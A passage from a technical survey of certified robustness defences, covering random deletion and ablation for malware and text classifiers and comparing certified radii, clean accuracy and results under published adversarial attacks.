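A radius of this size can still matter in practice. Huang and colleagues ran a published set of rules for YARA, a tool that flags files containing listed patterns, on a sample from VTFeed. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so editing those bytes would usually defeat it. At 99.5% deletion on Sleipnir2, the smoothed classifier labelled 91% of files correctly with a guarantee that no set of 128 edits could change the label. Attacks that relocate code or append new sections typically change thousands or millions of bytes, far more than any of these radii cover.

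Because the false alarm rate is fixed, nearly all the errors the defence adds are missed malware, which overall accuracy doesn't show. The undefended network missed 1.8% of the malicious files in Sleipnir2, while the defence at 99.5% deletion missed 6.8%. The 86.9% accuracy on VTFeed implies that roughly a quarter of the malware there went undetected.

### Why the medians reach their maximum

A file needs a vote share of about 99.5% to get a radius of 68 at 99% deletion, and at least half of the files in each dataset reached that share. The base classifier gave nearly every copy of these files the same label, although each copy kept only one byte in a hundred.

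A better classifier could not raise these medians, because the deletion rate limits them. At 99.5% deletion, the median is one byte below the limit of 138 because of the sampling. Even if all 4,000 votes agree, the lower bound on the vote share is 99.93%, which certifies 137 bytes, and certifying 138 would take more votes.

The median also doesn't show how much clean accuracy is lost here to obtain the guarantee. At 99% deletion, the median was 68 bytes on both datasets, but clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Sleipnir2 and by 12 points on VTFeed.

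Huang and colleagues suggest that one reason accuracy stays high despite so much deletion is that 1,000 copies together contain much of the file. This can't explain almost unanimous votes, which require each copy to be enough on its own. Their other suggestions fit such votes better. A random sample of bytes preserves the file's approximate length and the frequency of each byte value, and a program may contain the same telltale material in many places.

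Sleipnir2 may also be an easy test. Its malicious and harmless files come from different sources, so general properties such as length could help separate them. In VTFeed, both kinds come from the same feed, and the loss of accuracy was much larger.

A simpler explanation for the collapse at 99.9% may be that the network had to classify shorter sequences than it had trained on. During training, Huang and colleagues kept at least 500 bytes in every copy, because MalConv examines 500 bytes at a time. At test time, deleting 99.9% of a 250,000-byte file leaves only about 250.

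The defence can also delete whole machine instructions, using a disassembler to divide the file into instructions. At 99.5% deletion, clean accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 instructions, each of which may contain several bytes. However, changing one byte can make the disassembler divide the code after it differently, and every instruction that changes as a result counts against the radius.

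### Hiding bytes instead of deleting them

Huang and colleagues also trained MalConv with Levine and Feizi's ablation, replacing the hidden bytes with a special value. When both methods removed the same share of the file, ablation had lower certified accuracy than deletion at every radius, even though its certificate covers only substitutions, which is an easier task.

The formulas can't explain this. For the same vote share, deletion has a slightly larger guarantee than ablation with a fixed number of visible bytes, but the difference is negligible in a file of hundreds of thousands of bytes, so ablation must have produced worse votes.

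Replacing hidden bytes with a special value made the network harder to train than deleting them did. The special value filled most of the input and dominated the training signal, and even after Huang and colleagues corrected for this, the network learned more slowly and ended with a higher error. The width of MalConv's window probably contributed. With 99% of the bytes hidden, a 500-byte window contains about five real bytes, whereas after deletion it contains 500, drawn from a stretch of about 50,000.

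Shorter inputs also save time. One pass through the training files at 99% took 329 seconds with deletion and 1,788 seconds with ablation.

### Favouring the malicious class

Attackers usually want malware to pass as harmless, and seldom the reverse. The defence can use this by flagging a file when a share t of its copies look malicious, with t well below one half. A malicious file is then safe until its share falls to t, so its radius becomes

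r = ⌊log(1 + t − p) / log q⌋.

A harmless file must keep more than 1 − t of its votes, so its radius shrinks. The table gives the results on Sleipnir2 at 99.5% deletion, with each maximum in brackets.

| Share of votes needed to flag a file | Malware missed | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) |
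| 5% | 6.6% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) |

Lowering the threshold to 5% quadrupled the radius for malware without increasing the number of missed files. Raising the deletion rate to 99.9% gave a radius of 688 but lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points.

Lowering the threshold below 5% gains little. If ten malicious votes in a thousand are enough to flag a file, the base classifier must almost never mistake a copy of a harmless file for malware. To keep false alarms at 0.5%, Huang and colleagues had to make the base classifier less likely to vote malicious, which also reduced its malicious votes for real malware. The published radii imply that the vote share of the median malicious file was about 99.5% with a threshold of 5%, 96% with 1% and 93% with 0.5%. The highest median radius is 582 bytes, at a threshold of 1%, but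 a threshold of 5% comes within four bytes of that and gives harmless files a radius of 10 instead of 1.

### From bytes to words

In 2024, Huang and colleagues extended the method to classifiers with more than two labels and applied it to words, calling their version CERT-ED. Their certificate uses the margin condition with Δ = 1 − q^r and covers r edits of any kind.

They used RoBERTa as the base classifier and tested it on AG News and four datasets of longer texts: IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), SpamAssassin (emails), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the median certified radius in words.

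| Dataset | Average words | Undefended | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
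| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

The maximum certifiable radii at these rates are 3, 6, 13 and 68 words. SpamAssassin and LUN reach the maximum at 80% and 90%, as the malware detectors did, but at 99% every dataset falls far below it. At that rate, a 228-word email keeps about two words, which often aren't enough for a clear vote.

On AG News, accuracy at 99% deletion was no better than guessing among the four topics. At that rate, about 68% of the copies of a 38-word item contain no words. The base classifier has to give every empty copy the same label, so that label wins almost every vote, whatever the item's topic.

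Length is only part of the explanation. Emails in SpamAssassin and reviews in IMDB have nearly the same average length, but at 95% deletion the spam filter lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy and the review classifier lost 7.9. As with masking, a review's verdict can depend on one or two words, whereas Huang and colleagues point out that signs of fake news are usually spread throughout the text. If deletion removes "not" from "not good", the remaining copy looks like praise, with no gap to suggest that a word is missing.

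Masking leaves such gaps, which helps on short texts. On AG News at a rate of 90%, RanMASK was 0.7 points more accurate than CERT-ED, and its median radius was one word larger. On the longer texts, deletion generally did better. At a rate of 95%, CERT-ED labelled 85.6% of the IMDB reviews correctly, while RanMASK did no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues suggest that hundreds of mask symbols may confuse the base model. Deletion was also about three times as fast.

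On SatNews, CERT-ED at 80% deletion was more accurate than the undefended model. RoBERTa accepts only about 500 words or word fragments at once, so it may cut off the end of a long article, while the shortened copies fit. In that case, the higher accuracy would come from the shorter inputs rather than from voting.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate treats a 50-word email and a 1,000-word email alike, although the long one could lose far more words and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel*, published in November 2025, therefore lets the rate depend on the length of the text. For a text of n words, the rate is

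q = max(q₀, 1 − k/n).

Here q₀ is the minimum deletion rate, and k is the number of words an average-length text keeps at that rate. Shorter texts lose a share q₀ of their words, while longer texts all keep about k words.

With a minimum deletion rate of 90% on SpamAssassin, k is 23. A 100-word email keeps ten words on average, and a 230-word email keeps 23. The longer emails also keep 23 on average, so the deletion rate rises to 95% for 460 words and 97.7% for 1,000 words. The defence can certify at most 6 substituted words for the two shorter emails, 13 for the 460-word email and 29 for the 1,000-word email.

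The proof becomes harder because an insertion now changes the deletion rate as well as the text. Adding one word to a 460-word email raises the rate from 95% to 95.01%, which makes copies with many surviving words slightly rarer. For selections from the common subsequence, the size of this effect depends only on how many words survive. The proof can therefore group the selections by that number and assume the worst case, in which the leading label's votes come from the groups that become rarer. An algorithm then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r, using only the number of each.

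The next table shows how clean accuracy and the mean certified radius change as the minimum rate rises. Each cell gives both values, and misclassified texts count as 0 in the mean radius. Yelp contains customer reviews that the classifier must sort into five classes by star rating.

| Minimum deletion rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9%, 0.16 | 94.6%, 0.34 | 98.2%, 0.53 | 99.3%, 0.53 |
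| 70% | 65.3%, 0.41 | 91.3%, 1.01 | 98.0%, 1.61 | 99.1%, 1.55 |
| 80% | 63.1%, 0.61 | 90.6%, 1.61 | 98.0%, 3.20 | 98.7%, 2.96 |
| 90% | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
| 95% | 48.4%, 1.41 | 85.3%, 4.26 | 97.7%, 11.58 | 96.2%, 9.64 |

Between the first row and the last, clean accuracy fell by 15.6 points for each additional word of mean radius on Yelp, 2.4 on IMDB, 0.3 on LUN and 0.04 on SpamAssassin. These rates differ by a factor of several hundred, although the rule and the type of network were the same.

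Yelp is the hardest case. The reviews average 134 words, so at a minimum deletion rate of 95% a typical copy contains only six or seven. The difference between four stars and five can depend on one qualification, and even the undefended model was right only 69.3% of the time. When a copy omits the qualification, the model is likely to predict a neighbouring rating. This reduces the leading label's margin even where it still wins, which would explain why the certified radius on Yelp increased so little for the accuracy lost. At every setting, at least half of the reviews had no certificate for even one edit.

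Spam is much easier to recognise from fragments because it tends to repeat its sales language throughout, so a dozen scattered words usually include some of it. Most copies therefore get the same label, and when they do, a higher deletion rate gives a larger certified radius.

### Four defences compared

*AdaptDel* compares the adaptive rule with RanMASK, CERT-ED and an undefended model at a rate of 90%. AdaptDel+, a refined version, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The published table labels its IMDB results "SpamAssassin" and its SpamAssassin results "Yelp". The table below corrects these names to match the paper's other results. Cells again give clean accuracy and mean radius.

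| Defence | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 69.3% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| RanMASK | 57.2%, 0.61 | 86.9%, 2.33 | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.9%, 4.83 |
| CERT-ED | 58.6%, 0.75 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 98.2%, 4.94 |
| AdaptDel | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2%, 0.77 | 88.1%, 2.77 | 96.9%, 12.35 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

RanMASK and CERT-ED have similar radii on the three datasets with longer texts. CERT-ED also protects against insertions and deletions, and its clean accuracy is still slightly higher on all four datasets.

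Compared with CERT-ED, AdaptDel raised the mean radius by between 14% and 32% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It improved the radius mainly for long texts, as its rule was designed to do. The median number of altered texts covered by a certificate rose by a factor of about 1.9 on IMDB, 1.3 on SpamAssassin and 17 on LUN. For comparison, increasing the radius by one edit would multiply this number by more than a million.

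Most of AdaptDel+'s large gain on SpamAssassin and LUN comes from deleting more words. With its minimum deletion rate raised to 95%, the simpler AdaptDel reached mean radii of 11.58 and 9.64 on these datasets, close to those of AdaptDel+, with clean accuracy about one point higher. On Yelp, AdaptDel+ had a lower mean radius and lower clean accuracy than AdaptDel with a 90% minimum. The search for the best number of words relies on small samples of votes, and *AdaptDel* acknowledges that its results can be unstable.

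*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies robustness under edit distance without deleting anything. It calculates a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far one edit can move a classifier's scores. This avoids thousands of votes per text, but the method works only for convolutional classifiers, and according to *AdaptDel* its accuracy and guarantees are both well below those of random deletion.

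## What certified accuracy does not show

Certified accuracy counts only the inputs for which a proof exists, so a defence may keep much higher accuracy under a real attack. On MNIST with 45 visible pixels, the median certified radius was 8 pixels, but Levine and Feizi's attack on the same classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels.

### A pixel attack on seven MNIST classifiers

Levine and Feizi used the Pointwise attack, which uses only a classifier's outputs and tries to change as few pixels as possible. They ran it from ten random starts per image and kept the best result. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack, along with a defence that learns what images of each digit look like.

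| Model | Clean accuracy | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 9 |
| The same, with images reduced to black and white | 98.5% | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 |
| Network trained against small changes to every pixel | 98.8% | 4 |
| Schott and colleagues' defence | 99.0% | 16.5 |
| The same, with images reduced to black and white | 99.0% | 22 |
| Random ablation, k = 45 | 96.7% | 31 |

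Ablation's clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than the best earlier defence's, but it forced the attack to change nine more pixels. The network trained against small changes to every pixel did worst, so robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Ablation has the same limitation, since a certificate for eight pixels does not cover slight changes to all 784.

The comparison is rough. Levine and Feizi attacked only 275 images, because each query to the defence took 10,000 runs of the base classifier. They copied the figures for the other models from Schott and colleagues and counted an abstention as a successful attack, which lowers the figure for ablation. They tried only this attack, which does not exploit how ablation works. Schott and colleagues had also designed an attack to exploit the structure of their own defence.

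The certified median of 8 pixels is close to the 9 pixels that the attack needed against the ordinary network, but this does not show that the two classifiers are equally robust, because 8 is a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change to fool the certified classifier, while 9 is an upper bound on that number for the ordinary network.

### How much of the gap comes from the certificate

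Imperfect votes account for only 3 of the 23 pixels between 8 and 31. With 45 visible pixels, even a unanimous vote can certify at most 11, and the tightness theorem rules out a larger radius from vote shares alone. The other 20 pixels must come from robustness that cannot be proved from vote shares alone, smaller attacks that the search missed, or both.

The certificate assumes that the attacker wins every vote in which a changed pixel is visible, which is about 85% of the votes when the attacker changes 31 pixels. Suppose the correct label starts with 90% of the votes for an image, and the attack ends in an even split between two labels. The base classifier must then still be right on about 43% of the remnants that show a changed pixel. It withstood many of this attack's changes, although a better choice of pixels might have won the attacker more votes.

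Levine and Feizi had some reason to think their attack was good. Against ordinary networks, it needed a median of 9 pixels, similar to the mean of 8.5 for a well-known gradient-based attack. They did not try a gradient-based attack on ablation, because a vote count has no gradient. An attacker can get around this by averaging the base classifier's scores over many ablated copies, and similar averaging weakened ME-Net. A stronger attack might therefore need far fewer than 31 pixels. Abstentions aside, the certificate implies that the true median is at least 9, so it lies between 9 and 31.

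### Attacks on text classifiers

*AdaptDel* tests five published attacks on three voting defences and on FreeLB, a model trained on adversarial examples. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace important words with similar ones, DeepWordBug misspells words, and BAE-I and CLARE can also insert and delete words. The table gives accuracy on 200 film reviews from IMDB.

| Attack | AdaptDel | CERT-ED | RanMASK | FreeLB |
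|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0–89.0% | 86.0–88.5% | 87.5–88.5% | 94.0% |
| BAE-I | 66.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 73.0% |
| CLARE | 66.5% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 54.0% | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 57.5% | 58.0% | 53.5% | 6.0% |
| TextFooler | 48.5% | 53.0% | 43.0% | 10.0% |

FreeLB had the highest accuracy without an attack and under BAE-I and CLARE, but BERT-Attack reduced its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The same attack reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.5% to 57.5%. An attacker can choose the most effective method, so each defence's lowest accuracy matters most. Using those figures for attacked reviews, AdaptDel has higher average accuracy than FreeLB once more than about 16% of the reviews come from an attacker.

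How much voting helped depended on the task. On the SpamAssassin spam emails, every voting defence kept at least 93% accuracy under every attack, while TextFooler reduced FreeLB to 51%. On LUN, the unreliable-news dataset, FreeLB never fell below 87%, so voting had less room to improve accuracy.

These figures are also upper bounds. Each attack was limited to 3,000 queries and two hours per text, and a text counted as correctly classified if time ran out. The defences used only 100 votes per query, which made their answers noisy. Zeng and colleagues had found that vote counts can also hide the small changes in score that word-by-word attacks rely on.

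### Why a larger radius may not help

In the certification tests at a deletion rate of 90%, AdaptDel's mean radius on IMDB was about half a word larger than CERT-ED's. Under attack, CERT-ED did as well as AdaptDel or slightly better in all five tests. With 200 reviews, these differences are too small to rank the two, but there is no sign that the larger radius helped.

*AdaptDel* explains this by noting that its deletion rule suits the worst case assumed by the certificate, which may differ from what a particular attack does. For example, in a 460-word review with ten changed words, CERT-ED deletes 90% of the words, so each copy keeps about 46, and 65% of the copies contain a changed word. AdaptDel deletes 95%, so each copy keeps about 23, and only 40% contain a changed word. The certificate depends on the share of copies that contain a changed word, so it favours AdaptDel.

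However, the changed words make up about 2% of the surviving text in both cases. With AdaptDel they appear in fewer copies, but one changed word among 23 is more likely to alter the label than one among 46. These two effects can cancel out.

### Malware attacks far outside the certificate

Huang and colleagues tested their deletion defence for malware detectors against five published attacks, one of them in two versions. In four of these six tests, the attack succeeded no more often against the defence than against the undefended network on either dataset. In the other two, the defence did better than the undefended network on one dataset and worse on the other.

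The certificate accounts for little of this. At a 97% deletion rate, it can cover changes to at most 22 bytes. Only one attack typically changed so few, a median of 17 bytes in the file's header, and it succeeded against even the undefended network on fewer than 1% of files. The attacks that often succeeded changed between 17,000 and 2.1 million bytes.

The largest changes came from GAMMA, which appends sections of harmless programs to a malicious file. If GAMMA adds 2.1 million bytes to a 250,000-byte file, almost nine-tenths of every shortened copy comes from harmless programs. Taking more votes does not help, because all the copies are diluted in the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest that the added material overwhelms the signs of malware.

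The GAMMA results also show how a test can overstate robustness. On the Sleipnir2 files, GAMMA succeeded 99.2% of the time against the undefended network and 54.1% of the time against the defence. But when Huang and colleagues tested the defence on the files GAMMA had built against the undefended network, 99.6% succeeded, so an attacker who ignored the defence would have done much better than one who attacked it directly.

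### When the right answer changes

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label will stay the same, which is desirable only if the correct label does too. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which becomes "He hates cat" when one word changes. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word must give both sentences the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them.

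Ablation avoids some of these errors. It can usually certify a sentence only if most copies get the right label while the changed word is hidden, so a sentence with a single telling word is unlikely to be certified. Errors from negation are harder to avoid. Changing "is" to "isn't" in "This is a wonderful and moving film" reverses the verdict but leaves "wonderful" and "moving" in place. Most masked copies would still look like praise, so the classifier could be certified to keep the positive label even though it is now wrong.

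Certified accuracy compares the prediction with the label of the original text, so it does not count errors that arise when an attacker's changes alter the true label. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if the attacker's changes do not change the true label.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether changing some of the pixels in an MNIST image can change the digit people see. For each of 100 images, they found the most similar training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and copied groups of the differing pixels from it into the original. Forty people then labelled the results. For 55 of the 100 images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit, and the median change in those images was 25 pixels.

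The classifiers that best resisted pixel attacks were worse at detecting these changes. An undefended network matched people's labels on 80% of the altered digits, compared with 58% for Schott and colleagues' defence and 47% for its black-and-white version. Tramèr and colleagues did not test random ablation, but the same problem could affect the 31-pixel figure for that defence. Suppose people read an image as a different digit after 25 pixels change, but the Pointwise attack had to change 31 to succeed. Either the classifier wrongly kept the old label at 25, or it correctly changed its label and the attack failed to find that smaller change.

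A certificate can guarantee that a network keeps its original label even when a change to the image alters what people see in it. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network with a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This threat model differs from the one used for ablation defences. On 100 images altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

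Ablation on MNIST mostly avoids this problem, since keeping 45 pixels visible limits the certified radius to 11. The problem may still affect the largest radii. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and a defence that keeps only ten pixels visible certified about 18% of the test images at a radius of 20.

### Restricting the attacker or the task

Some defences, such as SAFER, answer the objection by certifying only changes that preserve the meaning. They assume the attacker can only replace words with listed synonyms, so "likes" may become "loves" but not "hates". This makes the guarantee much weaker, because real attackers don't have to keep to the list.

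Another option is to use these certificates only for tasks where the evidence for a label is spread throughout the input. Changing three words seldom turns spam into an ordinary email or a sports report into business news. But this restriction excludes tasks such as judging reviews, where a single word can matter most, so an attacker needs to change very little.

Malware falls between these cases. Editing a few bytes can break a malicious program, but the certificate still requires the detector to flag it. Huang and colleagues accept this because covering files that no attacker would use only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. Flagging broken malware also does little harm. However, the stronger requirement may reduce the certified radius, since the proof must also cover edits that would break the attacker's program.

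*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for bounded changes, including changes to a limited number of pixels, as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. The argument is persuasive for small radii, because a classifier that changes its answer when one irrelevant pixel changes is clearly unreliable. It gives less reason to pursue ever larger radii, which may include changes that should alter the answer.

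### Certificates for wrong labels

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate does not show that a prediction is right or that the input is free of tampering. For example, a classifier that always returns the same label can certify every input. Researchers running a test know the true labels and can discard certificates for wrong answers, but the user of a deployed system can't.

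A certificate on a received image rules out a changed label only if the attacker's limit is within the certified radius. For example, an attacker who can change 60 pixels may be able to produce an image with the wrong label and a certified radius of 8 pixels. The same condition applies to images that may already carry a patch.

Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where not to search for adversarial examples, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

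### Uneven losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that smoothing with Gaussian noise shrinks a label's region of input space if other labels' regions wholly or partly enclose it. This makes accuracy uneven across classes, and training on noisy images does not necessarily prevent it.

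Training with stronger noise can reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) quotes results for an image classifier trained with noise. With light noise, accuracy was 67% on cats, the worst class, and 92% on the best class. With stronger noise, it was 22% on cats and 68% on ships. The suggested reason is that images of cats lie mostly in enclosed regions, while images of ships lie mostly in regions that expand as the noise grows.

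These figures do not transfer directly to ablation, which hides pixels instead of shifting their values. Levine and Feizi's accuracies are averages over all classes. Their 78.25% on CIFAR-10 could come from similar accuracy on every class, or from 84.5% on nine classes and 22% on the tenth.

Ablation could reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others, because the base classifier must label even ablated images that contain no useful evidence. On MNIST, an ablated image whose remaining pixels are all black background is most likely to be a 1, the digit with the least ink. A classifier trained on many such images would tend to favour 1 at the expense of accuracy on other digits.

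Huang and colleagues' malware detectors, which use random deletion, lost accuracy almost entirely on malware, because the researchers had fixed the false alarm rate in advance. A different threshold would have divided the loss differently, so the operator partly decides how much accuracy each class loses to the guarantee.

### Short and long inputs

The loss of accuracy also varies with text length, and RanMASK lost more on short news items. The guarantee varies with length too. At a fixed deletion rate of 90%, it covers up to six changed words, which is 12% of a 50-word email but only 0.6% of a 1,000-word one. AdaptDel's rule raises the long email's limit to 2.9% and leaves the short email's limit unchanged.

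*AdaptDel* divides the Yelp reviews into four groups by length. The adaptive rule clearly raises certified accuracy in the longest group, but the results for the two shortest are mixed. On LUN, the refined version, AdaptDel+, had the largest mean radius over the whole dataset but did worse than the other methods on the shortest texts.

Attackers can exploit differences between the test data and the inputs a classifier receives in use. The emails in SpamAssassin average 228 words, but a spammer can send one with only 20. Certified accuracy measured on the longer emails could then considerably overstate the protection against the spam that arrives.
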